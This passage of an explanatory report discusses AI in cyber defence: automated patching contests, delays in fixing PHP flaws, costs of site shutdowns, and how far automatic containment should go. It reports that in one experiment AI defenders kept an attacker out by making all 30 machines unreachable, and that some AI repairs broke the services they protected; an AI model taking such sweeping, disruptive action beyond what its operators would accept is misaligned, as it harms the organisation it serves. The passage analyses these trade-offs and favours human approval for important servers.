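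Defenders could also respond sooner by writing patches faster. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge required entrants to build systems that find and repair flaws. Together, the finalists' systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). Google says it already uses an AI agent called CodeMender to fix flaws automatically.

Experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory suggest that such repairs can be good but need careful checking, because some broke the services they were meant to protect.

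In the PHP case, the main obstacle was agreeing on a repair, not writing one. PHP's security team had known about one of the flaws since 2024. According to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), the possible fixes risked breaking existing software, creating new ways to crash websites, or requiring changes to many extensions that other people maintained. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months, partly because nobody knew how to use the flaw to break in.

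An AI system could have written all of those fixes within hours, but the team would still have had to choose whose software to break. AI may help more with the next step, by testing each candidate fix against the programs that depend on the software being patched. The patch must then be installed on the affected computers. The US government gave federal agencies eight days from the release of the PHP patches, until 29 October, to install them.

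### When the response does the damage

A hurried response can harm the organisation it is meant to protect. Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, and Constantin adds that Japanese banks also went offline. These interruptions were meant to prevent break-ins that might never have happened.

Closing the sites may still have been reasonable. Suppose that a break-in would keep a website down for 200 hours and that closing the site for 24 hours would prevent it. Closing it would then be worthwhile if the chance of a break-in that day were above 12%. The small number of known break-ins suggests that few sites faced a risk that high, but their owners had to decide on the first day, before anyone knew how well the exploits worked.

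In the experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, AI defenders kept the attacker out by making all 30 machines unreachable. A company could not tolerate that for long, and automatic containment raises the same problem every day.

False alarms cause repeated disruption. If software wrongly isolates one machine in a thousand each day (an invented rate), a company with 5,000 machines will lose the use of five a day. Isolating five laptops inconveniences a few employees, but if one of the machines is the server that processes payments, the company may lose more money in an hour than it would from an ordinary intrusion.

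One compromise is to let software isolate laptops and lock ordinary accounts immediately, while a person decides about important servers. The intruder would then lose some machines and accounts within seconds but might keep others until somebody approved further action. An agent that could only repeat its plan would often fail after losing that access, but one at level 2 could use the delay to continue from the machines and accounts it still had.
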